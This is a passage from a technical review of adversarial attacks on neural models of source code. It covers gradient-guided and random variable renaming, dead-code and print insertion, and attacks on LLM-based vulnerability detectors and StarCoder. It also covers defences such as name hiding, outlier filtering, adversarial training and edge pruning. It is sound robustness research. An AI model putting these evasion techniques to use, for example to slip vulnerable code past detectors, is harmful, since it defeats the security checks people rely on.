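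In a GGNN, the message that travels along an edge depends on the sending node and the type of edge. Brockschmidt (2019), in *GNN-FiLM*, made it depend on the receiving node as well:

```
GGNN:      message from u to v = W_ℓ · h_u
GNN-FiLM:  message from u to v = σ( γ ⊙ (W_ℓ · h_u) + β )      with γ, β = g_ℓ(h_v)
```

Here ℓ is the edge type, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and g_ℓ is a learned function. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation, a technique from models that answer questions about images. In those models, the question determines how the model scales the image's features.

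GNN-FiLM can block all messages that reach a node along one type of edge by setting γ and β near zero, whereas the gates in a GGNN act on the sum of all incoming messages, after useful and harmful ones have been mixed. GNN-FiLM's control is still fairly coarse, because messages to a node along the same type of edge share the same γ and β. It cannot block the message from a single renamed neighbour and keep the others of that type.

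### A renaming in another method

Yefet and colleagues tested both graph networks on variable misuse, a task that Allamanis and colleagues devised. The model receives C# code with one use of a variable blanked out and must choose among the variables that are in scope and have the right type, so a wrong choice still compiles but introduces a bug. Allamanis and colleagues add a node to the program's graph for the blank and one for each candidate, and give each candidate the data-flow edges it would have if it filled the blank. Brockschmidt reports that on unseen files from the projects used in training, GNN-FiLM fills 87.0 percent of blanks correctly and the GGNN 85.7 percent.

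DAMP does not change the correct variable or the target. In one example, the code has two fields, `SourceType` and `DestinationType`, that share the same type, and the GGNN correctly fills a blank in the method `Equals` with `DestinationType`. After DAMP renames the variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, the GGNN predicts `SourceType` instead.

The renaming left every syntax and data-flow edge unchanged, but a graph model that reads names is still exposed to renaming, like any other model that reads them. Message passing can also spread the effect of a changed name to other nodes, including those for code the attacker never edited.

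Yefet and colleagues don't trace how the effect reached `Equals`, but there is a likely route. Yefet and colleagues attacked the networks through Brockschmidt's code, which adds a node for each word that several names share. If `destination` and `DestinationType` both connect to such a node, they are only two steps apart, however far apart they are in the file. In five of the paper's six C# examples, the renamed variable's old name shares a word with the right answer or the wrong one. Related names are common within one file, though, so this is only suggestive. (Bielik and Vechev's defence for type inference models, which removes edges from the graph, would cut some routes of this kind.)

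### Success rates for the three models

The figures are attack success rates in percent, since every attack began from a correct prediction. The random-name column counts any wrong answer as a success, and each random search had as many tries as DAMP had against the same model.

| Model and task | Edit | Random names | DAMP, any wrong answer | DAMP, chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java method naming | Renaming | 65.9 | 94.0 | 17.2 to 89.6 |
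| code2vec, Java method naming | Unused declaration | 45.1 | 78.2 | 1.7 to 77.4 |
| GGNN, C# variable misuse | Renaming | 3.8 | 42.0 | 31.0 |
| GNN-FiLM, C# variable misuse | Renaming | 4.4 | 16.5 | 12.4 |

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 94 percent for non-targeted attacks and 89 percent for targeted ones. The 94 percent covers all the methods tested, but the 89 percent applies to a single target label, `mergeFrom`. For the other nine labels, renaming succeeded between 17 and 52 percent of the time, and the average over all ten was 39 percent. Inserting dead code succeeded 17 percent of the time on average, or about 11 percent without `mergeFrom`. Yefet and colleagues think renaming works better because it changes a variable everywhere it appears, while an unused declaration adds one small piece of code.

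Random names alone fooled code2vec on 66 percent of methods. Rabin and colleagues found a much lower rate on Java-large, where renaming to names like `var0` turned 17 percent of code2vec's correct answers wrong. The number of tries may explain most of the difference. If each search tried six names and the tries were independent, a success rate of about 16 percent per try would be enough to reach 66 percent overall.

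Names chosen by gradient fooled the GGNN 42 percent of the time, about eleven times as often as random strings of characters did. A model can be stable under arbitrary renaming and still have many weak points that a search will find. The GGNN's good record under fixed rewrites in method naming is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who has its weights.

The experiment cannot show that graph networks resist renaming better than code2vec, even though the results in the table look that way. Code2vec chose among about 200,000 method names, while the graph networks chose among two to five variables. DAMP could rename any variable in the Java methods, but only unrelated ones in the C# code. Code2vec also had about 350 million trained parameters, compared with 1.6 million in the GGNN. Yefet and colleagues mention most of these differences and say that ranking the models' robustness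 was not their goal. They also report no dead-code results for the graph networks.

The two graph networks can be compared more directly, because they had the same task and data. DAMP succeeded less than half as often against GNN-FiLM as against the other network, even though it was allowed ten steps instead of three. Yefet and colleagues suggest the main reason is that GNN-FiLM's messages depend on both ends of an edge, so an attack on one node has less effect. GNN-FiLM may also rely more on the program's structure and less on names.

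But GNN-FiLM also had ten layers to the GGNN's six, and about seven times as many parameters, so the messages may not be why it was more stable. Yefet and colleagues cite code2vec's large number of parameters as one reason for its weakness, but the larger graph network was the more stable of the two. The gradient may also have been less useful for guiding the search through ten layers, in which case a different search might find adversarial names that DAMP missed. Training a GGNN with ten layers and a similar number of parameters to GNN-FiLM would help separate these explanations.

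### Hiding names and flagging outliers

Yefet and colleagues tested their defences only on code2vec. They measured the cost in accuracy on methods that the undefended model names correctly, so its F1 score is 100 by construction. The last two columns give the success rates of non-targeted attacks. (For the undefended model under dead code, the paper has 78 percent in one table and 77 in another.)

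| Defence | F1 without an attack | Renaming (%) | Unused declaration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 78 |
| Hide variable names from the trained model | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Train and test without variable names | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide one name if it is an outlier | 98 | 26 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 95 | 31 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial versions | 85 | 86 | 69 |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 93 | 93 | 69 |

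Replacing every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol makes renaming pointless. F1 falls by 20 points if the model was trained with names, but by only 10 if it was also trained without them. Code2vec lost far more in Alon and colleagues' test without leaf values, but this defence hides only variable names and keeps other clues, such as the names of called methods. The 10-point figure may slightly overstate the loss, because the test set leaves out any methods that only the retrained model gets right.

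The zero for dead code is less convincing, although Yefet and colleagues describe these defences as completely robust by construction. The attacker can no longer choose a useful variable name, but the inserted line still adds paths to the bag. Rabin and colleagues found that an unused declaration changed some of code2vec's correct answers without any search for a name. An attacker could also put a revealing string or method call in the dead code, which this defence would not hide.

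Hiding names might reduce a graph network's accuracy much less. When Allamanis and colleagues removed all the text labels from their GGNN's nodes, its accuracy on variable misuse fell only from 85.5 to 84.3 percent. But that network still used each variable's type, unlike Brockschmidt's versions, which Yefet and colleagues attacked. In newer models, the effect depends on the task. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that large language models are much worse at explaining what code is for when it has no meaningful names.

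Outlier detection finds the variable whose vector is farthest from the average vector of the other names and constants in the method. If the distance is more than 2.7, it replaces that name with "unknown" in the model's input, so it hides at most one name per method. Yefet and colleagues picked this threshold on validation data. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also hide more names that are not adversarial.

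On average the filter is worth using, since it cuts the success rate of non-targeted renaming from 94 to 26 percent and needs no retraining, though it lowers F1 by 2 points. Its effect on targeted renaming varies widely between targets. With the filter, renaming towards `mergeFrom` almost never worked, but renaming towards `load` still worked 40 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent without it.

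These figures are also for an attacker who knows the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could limit the search to names close enough to the average to pass. Newer attacks already tend to use inconspicuous names. The one in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) takes names from unrelated programs and keeps those spelled most like the original. It is unclear whether such names would get past this filter, because code2vec can give similarly spelled names very different vectors.

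Adversarial training did about as well as the filter. It trained the model on each method along with a copy renamed by one step of DAMP, which made training about three times slower. Fine-tuning an already trained model on renamed methods alone worked much worse and reduced accuracy more. Cutting the vocabulary to 10,000 names barely helped, and with 50,000 or 100,000 names the model was slightly more vulnerable to renaming than the original.

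Gradient-guided names still work on much larger models. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) used them against detectors built on language models, and tested a defence that makes small random changes to the input. With this defence, the attack success rate fell from 43 to 35 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85 to 83 percent for the detector CodeAstra.

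### Transfer between graph networks

Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that adversarial names found on GNN-FiLM transfer to the GGNN, even though the two networks learned from the same data. They give no figures, so a weak effect is possible. They suggest that an attacker without access to the target model's weights could instead attack an imitation of it, but this would also work only if names transfer from the imitation to the original. Such transfer may be easier when both have the same architecture.

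Structural edits can transfer between graph networks. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) modified compiled functions to make them look like other functions, mostly by inserting dead branches and rearranging or replacing instructions. On a weighted measure of success, functions modified against one graph network, Gemini, scored 96 on another, GMN, and functions modified against GMN scored 65.5 on Gemini. Functions modified against models that read instructions in sequence scored only 40 to 44 on the graph networks. Even these lower scores may not reflect transfer, because the paper's figures imply a score of about 32 for unmodified functions on GMN under a stricter version of the measure.

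Gemini and GMN took the same eight features of each code block as input, so an edit that shifts those features affects both. An adversarial name depends on the vector that one network has learned for it, and another network may have learned a harmless vector for the same name. That could explain why the structural edits transferred and DAMP's names did not, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

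Attacks on pretrained models seem to transfer more easily. In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) used older pretrained encoders to choose what to insert and where, then tested the results on large language models for code, with success rates of up to 64 percent. One of their six insertions, an empty print statement, changes the program's output. They credit Yefet and colleagues with finding perturbations that transfer between models, but Yefet and colleagues report the opposite.

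*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) also found that attacks transfer between models that turn code into vectors for search. It suggests overlapping pretraining data as a possible cause, but too few developers disclose their data for anyone to check. Shared training data was apparently not enough on its own to make the names DAMP chose transfer from GNN-FiLM to the GGNN.

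## Type inference: five architectures under one attack

Code2vec and the graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attacked differed in task, programming language and number of possible answers. Bielik and Vechev gave five architectures the same task, training data and attack, so differences between their scores are much better evidence about the architectures.

The task is to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript, where programmers may leave them out. A model must give every variable, constant and intermediate expression one of nine labels: string, number, boolean, void, a function that returns one of those four, or "other". The TypeScript compiler supplies the correct labels. The data is 3,000 files from popular GitHub projects, split equally between training, validation and testing.

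### The five networks

All five networks start from the syntax tree and get both the type and the value of each node.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control what its running state keeps. It takes the tree's nodes as a list, each parent before its children, and processes the list in both directions.

Hellendoorn, Bird and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepTyper in *Deep learning type inference* as a translator from a sequence of tokens to a sequence of types. It has two recurrent layers with a consistency layer between them. As *Advanced Graph-Based Deep Learning for Probabilistic Type Inference* (2020) explains, this layer takes the mean of the vectors of all identifiers with the same name and adds it back to each of them:

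```
h'_i = h_i + (1/k) · Σ_j h_j      summed over the k identifiers j that share i's name
```

The layer makes the network more likely to treat these identifiers as related but cannot guarantee it, according to *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023). Bielik and Vechev's version of DeepTyper takes tree nodes instead of tokens.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the simplest of the three graph models. It averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, with no gates to filter the incoming information. The GGNN is the same kind of gated network as in the method-naming experiment. The graph transformer uses self-attention, but each node attends only to its neighbours in the graph. In the paper's preprint, this network also learned how many steps of message passing each node needed, and half the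 nodes took fewer than three.

### 1,300 attempts at each answer

Bielik and Vechev's strict measure of robustness, under which one successful edit counts as failure, has this formula:

```
robustness = (1/N) · Σ_(x,y) r(x,y)

r(x,y) = 0   if some valid δ gives f(x + δ) ∉ {y, abstain}
         1   otherwise
```

Here x is a program together with the position to label, y is the correct type, and δ is a sequence of edits. Nobody can try every valid δ, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

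The attack makes 1,000 renaming attempts and 300 structural ones, without using the gradient. For each attempt, it draws a random probability, usually a low one, and changes each place in the program with that probability, so one attempt may rename several variables at once. Structural edits are about 70 times slower than renaming because the software has to turn its data back into programs, edit them and convert them again, which is probably why the attack makes fewer structural attempts.

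*Robust Models for Source Code* (Bielik, 2020) illustrates the edits on the line `v = parseInt(hex.substr(1), radix)`. An attacker may rename `hex` to `color`, replace 1 with 42, replace `radix` with `radix + 0`, or drop the assignment to `v`. `parseInt` still returns a number after each edit, although replacing the 1 changes the number's value.

The table gives medians over three training runs, in percent, from the results that Bielik and Vechev published with their code. "Lost" is the attack success rate, calculated here as 1 − robustness / accuracy.

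| Model | Accuracy, standard training | Robustness | Lost | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 44.9 | 49 | 87.5 | 51.9 | 41 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 52.4 | 41 | 87.1 | 55.1 | 37 |
| GCN | 82.6 | 49.1 | 41 | 81.9 | 49.3 | 40 |
| Graph transformer | 89.3 | 47.4 | 47 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 43 |
| GGNN | 86.6 | 52.1 | 40 | 86.1 | 57.9 | 33 |

Under standard training, DeepTyper, a sequence model, is the most robust, but only 7.5 points ahead of the least robust model. It is effectively tied with the GGNN, since the gap between them is well within the variation between runs. It leads the LSTM by several times that variation, even though the two are almost equally accurate.

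The consistency layer is the most likely explanation for this difference, though the two networks may also differ elsewhere (the published code describes the LSTM as one with attention). The layer averages the representations of all uses of a variable and passes the mean to each use, so an edit near one use affects the mean less than it affects that use's own representation. Renaming a variable keeps its uses grouped, because they all take the new name. The graph networks have edges between uses of the same variable, which serve much the same purpose. The links between uses may therefore be the useful part of the structure, and a recurrent network can have them too.

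The GCN's robustness score is low mainly because the model makes more mistakes before the attack. Under attack, it loses about the same share of its correct answers as DeepTyper and the GGNN do. The graph transformer is the most accurate of the five but loses almost as many correct answers as the LSTM does.

Adversarial training changes the ranking. The LSTM gains 7 points and overtakes the graph transformer and the GCN, which hardly improves. The GGNN moves ahead of DeepTyper by 2.7 points, but this lead is uncertain because DeepTyper's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.6.

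None of these scores is high. In a training log that Bielik and Vechev published, 62 percent of the labels are "other". If the test set has a similar mix, a program that ignored the code and always answered "other" would score about 62 percent for both accuracy and robustness, which is higher than all ten robustness figures in the table. Such a program would be useless, so a robustness score means little without the accuracy score.

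### What a prediction depends on

Bielik and Vechev argue that a model is vulnerable to changes in any part of the input its prediction depends on. An LSTM's prediction for one variable can depend on any token in the file, and their files contain up to 3,000 tokens. A graph network's prediction depends only on the nodes its message passing can reach.

By this argument, graph networks should be far more robust than LSTMs, and in the preprint they were. The LSTM scored 4.2 percent and the graph transformer 54.9 percent. In the final results they scored 44.9 and 47.4 percent, which reduced the gap from 51 points to 2.5.

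The preprint's attack made only 230 attempts per sample, and a larger attack should have lowered the LSTM's score, so the attack's size does not explain the improvement. The test samples changed, since the old log for the LSTM records 121,153 predictions, while the final percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 25,120. The edits or the LSTM itself may also have changed. Either way, the preprint is not good evidence that graph networks have a large natural advantage.

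Limited reach may help less than expected because edges between uses of a variable bring distant code closer in the graph, and an LSTM can learn to give distant code very little influence.

More training data did not fix the low robustness. In the preprint, training on about ten times as many programs raised the graph transformer's accuracy from 89.3 to 93.4 percent, but its robustness stayed between 54 and 55 percent. Adding adversarial training to the larger training set raised robustness to only 57 percent. The path models in the method-naming experiment had seemed to become more stable with more data, but that experiment tested one fixed edit at a time rather than the worst of hundreds.

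### Representation refinement

If irrelevant code is what exposes the model, one remedy is to disconnect it. Bielik and Vechev call their method for this representation refinement. It starts from a trained graph network and repeats three steps:

1. Score every node by how strongly it affects the prediction. The score is the size of the loss gradient at that node, scaled so that the scores add up to 1.
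2. Find the fewest edges that still connect every node with a score above a threshold to the node whose type the model must predict. Delete the rest.
3. Retrain the network on the thinner graphs with adversarial training.

The process stops when another round removes nothing more.

The second step cannot examine the whole program to decide which edges to keep, because a distant edit could then change which edges it keeps and make the model vulnerable again. Instead, the method makes one decision for each kind of edge, defined by the type of the edge and the types of the two nodes it joins. For example, it either keeps every tree edge from a Call to an Identifier or deletes them all.

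To choose the kinds, Bielik and Vechev treat the graph as a network of pipes. Each relevant node v sends 100 · a_v units of flow to the predicted node, where a_v is its score:

```
minimise     Σ_q cost_q                           over all kinds of edge q
subject to   0 ≤ flow(s→t) ≤ cost_q               for every edge s→t of kind q
             flow in + units sent = flow out      at every node but the predicted one
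```

A standard solver finds the lowest capacities that work for all the training programs together. The method then deletes any kind with a capacity of zero, because it is unnecessary.

Take the call from Bielik's example and suppose the model must predict the type of `parseInt`. A simplified tree looks like this:

```
Assign
├─ v
└─ Call
   ├─ parseInt
   └─ Arguments
      ├─ Call ─ hex.substr, 1
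      └─ radix
```

Messages can initially travel both up and down each edge. In this invented example, the scores are 0.55 for `parseInt`, 0.25 for the outer Call and 0.15 for Arguments, with the other 0.05 spread thinly over the remaining nodes. Call must send 25 units to `parseInt` and Arguments must send 15. The optimal solution sends 15 units from Arguments up to Call and all 40 from Call down to `parseInt`. Those two kinds of edge are kept, with capacities of 15 and 40, and every other kind is removed.

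The only useless edge left runs from Arguments down to the inner Call. It is the same kind of edge as the one from Arguments up to the outer Call, so the method has to keep both. The useless edge does no harm because it leads away from `parseInt`.

Only three of the nine nodes can now influence the answer. An attacker can rename `hex`, change the 1, rewrite `radix` or drop the assignment, and the network will still compute exactly the same result for `parseInt`, so no search over those edits can succeed. In Bielik's slides, the refined form of this call is `parseInt(_, _)`, which keeps only the function's name and the number of arguments.

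Refinement raised the GGNN's robustness from 57.9 to 67.0 percent and the graph transformer's from 50.0 to 62.3. The GGNN's accuracy was 87.7 percent, compared with 86.1 after adversarial training alone, and the share of correct answers it lost to the attack fell from 33 to 24 percent.

Deleting edges explains only part of these gains. The published command for the refined GGNN trains a chain of up to eight models. Each model labels the samples it predicts with high confidence and adds the predicted types to the program as input for the next model. The last model labels the remaining samples. For example, once the program includes the fact that `parseInt` returns a number, a later model can infer the type of `v` from the right-hand side of the assignment. Each model also has its own set of edges, whereas a single model making both predictions would have to keep every edge that either prediction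 needs.

Deleting edges works because a node with no path to the prediction cannot affect it, whatever weights the network has learned. When very few nodes remain, one can try every name in the vocabulary and prove that no renaming changes the prediction. An LSTM has no edges to delete because all its input passes through the same running state, and Bielik and Vechev say their method does not support recurrent networks. Transformers are easier to restrict because a mask can block attention between chosen tokens. Some code transformers already use the syntax tree as a mask.

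This ability to cut connections is a stronger argument for graph networks than their scores before refinement, which DeepTyper matched.

### Abstention and its price

The models in the chain can pass over a sample because they have a tenth label, "abstain". The loss for a sample with the correct label y is:

```
loss = −log( o · p_y + p_abstain )
```

The weight o sets the reward for answering. If a network has a probability q of being right, it gains by moving some probability from "abstain" to its answer only if q is greater than 1/o. Training starts with o = 9, the number of types, so the network hardly ever gains by abstaining. Training then lowers o towards 1, where the network should answer only if it is certain. After training, the user picks a confidence threshold that gives the desired accuracy.

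With abstention and refinement together, the models reach about 99 to 100 percent robustness, but they answer only roughly 30 percent of the samples.

The robustness formula counts abstaining as a success, even when the model answered correctly before the edit. The preprint shows how much this matters. The table covers models trained never to give a wrong answer:

| Model | Samples answered correctly before the attack (%) | Of these, still correct after every edit (%) | Of these, abstained after some edit (%) |
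|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, abstention | 8.5 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| LSTM, abstention and adversarial training | 8.7 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Graph transformer, abstention | 2.5 | 14.4 | 85.6 |
| Graph transformer, abstention and adversarial training | 2.0 | 28.9 | 71.1 |
| Graph transformer, also with refinement | 24.1 | 95.9 | 4.1 |

All five models are more than 99 percent robust by the formula, but an attacker can make the LSTM abstain on almost every sample for which it would have made a prediction. In type inference this is only a nuisance, because the programmer gets no suggestion. A vulnerability detector that abstained under attack would let the attacker's vulnerable code through unless a person checked every abstention.

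Refinement makes abstention useful here. The refined model answered about twelve times as many samples as the same network with adversarial training alone, and an attacker could rarely make it abstain. Some of the improvement came from using a chain of five models. With a slightly looser accuracy target of 99 percent, a single refined model answered 18 percent of the samples and a chain of twelve answered 39 percent.

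Some of those samples were probably very easy. Constants such as `16` made up about 13 percent of the positions in the training log, and the LSTM labelled nearly all of them correctly after one pass through the data.

### Where the evidence for a type lies

Type inference suits this method unusually well. The evidence for a type often lies within a few edges of the variable, as with the result of `parseInt` or a comparison, so the method can delete many edges without losing accuracy. Other tasks need more distant evidence. Naming a method takes evidence from its whole body, and a buffer overflow may depend on a length check many lines earlier. If a model lost its connection to that check, its predictions would be stable but wrong. Refinement may therefore add less in those tasks than the 9 to 12 points it added here.

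The experiment is also weak evidence about models that work from plain text, because even the LSTM gets its input from a parser. The preprint included an LSTM that took tokens instead. Its accuracy was 84.0 percent and its robustness 2.6 percent, compared with 88.0 and 4.2 percent for the LSTM that took tree nodes. The tree seems to have helped accuracy more than robustness, though both robustness scores were so close to zero that there was little room for a difference.

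Two features of the attack distort the scores in opposite directions. Some of its edits preserve only the type, so an attacker who needs the program to keep working could not use them. The models should therefore be at least as robust against behaviour-preserving edits as the table suggests. But the attack searches for edits at random, and a gradient-guided search like that of Yefet and colleagues might well lower all five scores, though not necessarily equally.

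### From deleted edges to corrected activations

Later work on removing irrelevant edges is sparse. Bielik and Vechev mention a variant by Abstreiter and colleagues that learns which edges to drop during training, without a separate solver. They also expected LambdaNet, another type inference model, to be robust, but did not test it. LambdaNet works from a graph of the dependencies between types, so its input leaves out much of the irrelevant code.

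The field has since moved towards pretrained language models, as *Learning Type Inference for Enhanced Dataflow Analysis* (2023) describes. These models take text as input, so they have no program graph to thin out. The closest equivalent to thinning is giving them only the relevant slice of a program.

Pretraining has not removed the weakness. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) attacked the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase. They started from types that the model predicted correctly in Python and TypeScript files, then renamed variables and types or deleted other type annotations until the prediction was wrong. In one 70-line Python file, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` changed the smaller model's prediction from the correct `dict` to a made-up type, `Repository`. Lucchetti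 and Guha discarded the programs on which their edits never succeeded, so they reported no attack success rate to compare with those of the five smaller networks.

Lucchetti and Guha countered the attack with activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors and leaves its input alone. They ran the model on the original and edited versions of many programs, averaged the difference between the vectors at the last token, and added that average to the model's vectors when it processed other edited programs. For the smaller model, this restored the correct type in 90 percent of the Python cases and 75 percent of the TypeScript cases in which they had renamed types. They conclude that the model could still work out the type, but the unusual code had kept it from recognising the task.

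Steering worked less well on programs with deleted annotations. Deleting an annotation does not change how the program runs, but it can remove evidence about the missing type that steering cannot restore. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from missing information rather than from the model's sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

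## Sequence models and syntax-tree models, before and after adversarial training

All five networks in Bielik and Vechev's final comparison took their input from a syntax tree. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, by Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, compares seq2seq, a recurrent network that takes a method as a sequence of subword tokens, with code2seq, the syntax-path model from the method-naming experiment. The study covers Java and Python, and it attacks the models both after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

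### An attacker with several moves

The attacker has a list of transformations and may apply k of them in a row. A k-adversary picks the sequence that gives the model the highest loss:

```
worst loss on x = max over q in Q^k of L(w, q(x), y)
```

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for the program and y for the correct answer. Q^k contains every sequence of k transformations, with every choice of new names or strings they need.

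An attacker cannot try every way of transforming a program, since even a function with three parameters allows about a trillion renamings if the vocabulary has 10,000 names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore split the search in two. They go through the sequences of transformations one by one, leaving a hole in the program wherever the attacker may choose a name or string. They then use the gradient to fill the holes, much as Yefet and colleagues do.

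Adversarial training puts this attacker inside the training loop:

```
min over w of average over (x, y) of [ max over q in Q^k of L(w, q(x), y) ]
```

The computation required grows quickly with k, since eight transformations give 8 sequences of length one and 32,768 of length five. Each rewritten program must also be parsed again before code2seq can process it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train with k = 1 and prepare the programs with holes in advance, leaving only the holes to be filled during training. They found that models trained this way were also more robust to longer sequences.

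### Eight edits, two models

The table shows how many F1 points the two models lost with each edit after ordinary training on Java-small. Before the edits, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq scored 41.4. "Random" means the attacker filled the holes at random.

| Edit | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
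| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrap code in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Under the gradient attack, code2seq lost less F1 than seq2seq on four edits and more on the other four. The worst single edit lowered each model's F1 by about a quarter. So the table gives little reason to call either model more vulnerable than the other after ordinary training.

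Code2seq has one conspicuous weakness, print statements. In the paper's example, it correctly predicts the name `indexOfTarget` for a Java method, but adding a few lines of logging changes its prediction to `search`. Although this edit changes the program's output, it leaves the correct method name unchanged, and programmers often add logging.

### Why code2seq is harder to make robust

A later version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* reports that code2seq was harder to make robust than the simpler baseline and had weaknesses that the baseline did not. A likely cause is that each leaf added to the syntax tree creates a path to every other leaf. Adding `System.out.println("x");` to the `sumArray` method increases its token count from 31 to 40, and the attacker's string is one of those 40 tokens. In the syntax tree, the same line adds four leaves, for a total of 16 leaves and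 120 pairs. The string is in 15 of those pairs, or one in eight.

But dead code and try-catch blocks also add leaves, and code2seq lost less than seq2seq on both. Multiplication alone can't be the reason.

Sampling is another possible explanation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a random sample of paths can leave out whole portions of a program. If the sample omits part of the attack, the network learns less from that training example. This could matter only in fairly long methods. With a limit of 200 paths, as in code2vec, a method with up to 20 leaves loses no paths, because it has at most 190 pairs of leaves and one path per pair. An easy test would be to compare short methods with long ones before and after adversarial training.

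A third possible reason, unrelated to trees, has better evidence. code2seq computes a name's vector by summing the vectors of its words, up to the first five. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) found a way to exploit this sum without using the model's gradient.

The length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs in the training data. Rare words have short vectors, more common words have longer ones, and the most common words have short ones again, presumably because a word that appears everywhere carries little information. An attacker can therefore find influential words by counting how often each word occurs. A name that repeats such a word five times has a vector five times as long as the word's.

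The attack picks one local variable at random and gives it a name built from the list of influential words. The table shows the F1 of three code2seq models on the Java-small test methods that have a local variable.

| Replacement name | Trained on Java-small | Java-med | Java-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 36.9 | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| One word with a long vector | 36.2 | 51.3 | 54.2 |
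| Five different such words | 26.3 | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| The same such word five times | 21.4 | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| The same frequent word five times | 23.1 | 34.5 | 38.8 |

The method in the last row needs only word counts from the training data, with no access to the model, and it works about as well as the method in the row above.

A single word lowered the Java-large model's score by 6.6 points and five copies lowered it by 24.8, so most of the damage comes from the way code2seq sums word vectors. If it averaged them instead, five copies would have the same vector as one. More training data didn't make code2seq more robust. The Java-large model lost more points than the Java-small model, and about the same share of its score.

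The attack can also put a chosen word into the predicted method name. When Springer and colleagues renamed a variable to five copies of `outliers`, that word appeared in the Java-large model's prediction 62 percent of the time. The rate varied a lot between words and was only 16 percent for `ixor`.

A recurrent network that reads tokens would receive the five copies as five separate inputs, each with a vector of ordinary length. Springer and colleagues found the same link between frequency and vector length in a bidirectional LSTM, but they reported no attack on it, so it is unclear whether a sequence model would resist these names.

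They did test code2seq after adversarial training of the kind Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose:

| code2seq, Java-small | No attack | Gradient attack | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.3 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial training | 36.7 | 34.2 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training removed about four fifths of the loss caused by the gradient attack but only about a sixth of the loss caused by five-word names. The gradient attack fills each hole with one token, so the model probably saw few names that long in training. The result is more worrying because both attacks replace names, yet little of the robustness carried over from one way of choosing them to the other.

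### An LSTM and a tree network under renaming

Code2seq breaks a tree into paths, while ASTNN, a network for classifying programs, splits it into larger pieces, with one subtree per statement. In `sumArray`, the declaration of `total`, the loop header, the addition and the return each get their own subtree. Working up from the leaves, ASTNN computes a vector for each node by combining the node's label with the sum of its children's vectors. It then takes the largest value of each vector entry across all nodes in the subtree to form one vector for the statement. A recurrent network reads these statement vectors in both directions.

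Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, attacked ASTNN and a bidirectional LSTM that reads tokens. The models had to identify which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. The programs came from an online judge, a website that automatically checks submitted solutions.

Their attack is MHM (short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), the black-box search that tries random names. At each step it renames one of the variables or functions that the program defines, and this rule decides whether the new name stays:

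```
probability of keeping the name = min( 1, (1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old) )
```

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If a new name lowers p from 0.98 to 0.96, the ratio is 2 and MHM always keeps the name. If the new name instead raises p to 0.99, the ratio is one half and MHM keeps the name half the time. Accepting some changes that raise p helps the search escape local optima.

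Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs for each model. They then added 2,000 adversarial programs to the training set of about 39,000 and retrained both models from scratch. All results are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9 | 71.3 | 94.0 | 46.4 |
| ASTNN | 98.2 | 92.1 | 98.1 | 54.7 |

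The tree network, ASTNN, was more accurate than the LSTM but much easier to fool. At these rates, the LSTM would still classify about 27 percent of all programs correctly under attack, and ASTNN about 8 percent. After retraining, the figures would be about 50 and 44 percent, which closes most of the gap between the two models. Retraining reduced accuracy very little.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues regard this defence as closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training proper, because the added programs do not adapt to the network as it learns. In the later version of their paper, training against an adaptive attacker beat augmentation in every evaluation.

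Renaming doesn't change the shape of the tree, so ASTNN must have relied heavily on the names at the leaves. Zhang and colleagues think that names were too good a clue in this dataset. One program used the variable `sushu`, which is Chinese for "prime number", and MHM fooled the model by changing it to `maxindex`. Names were also almost the only free text left, because the researchers had removed the comments and replaced all strings and numbers with placeholders.

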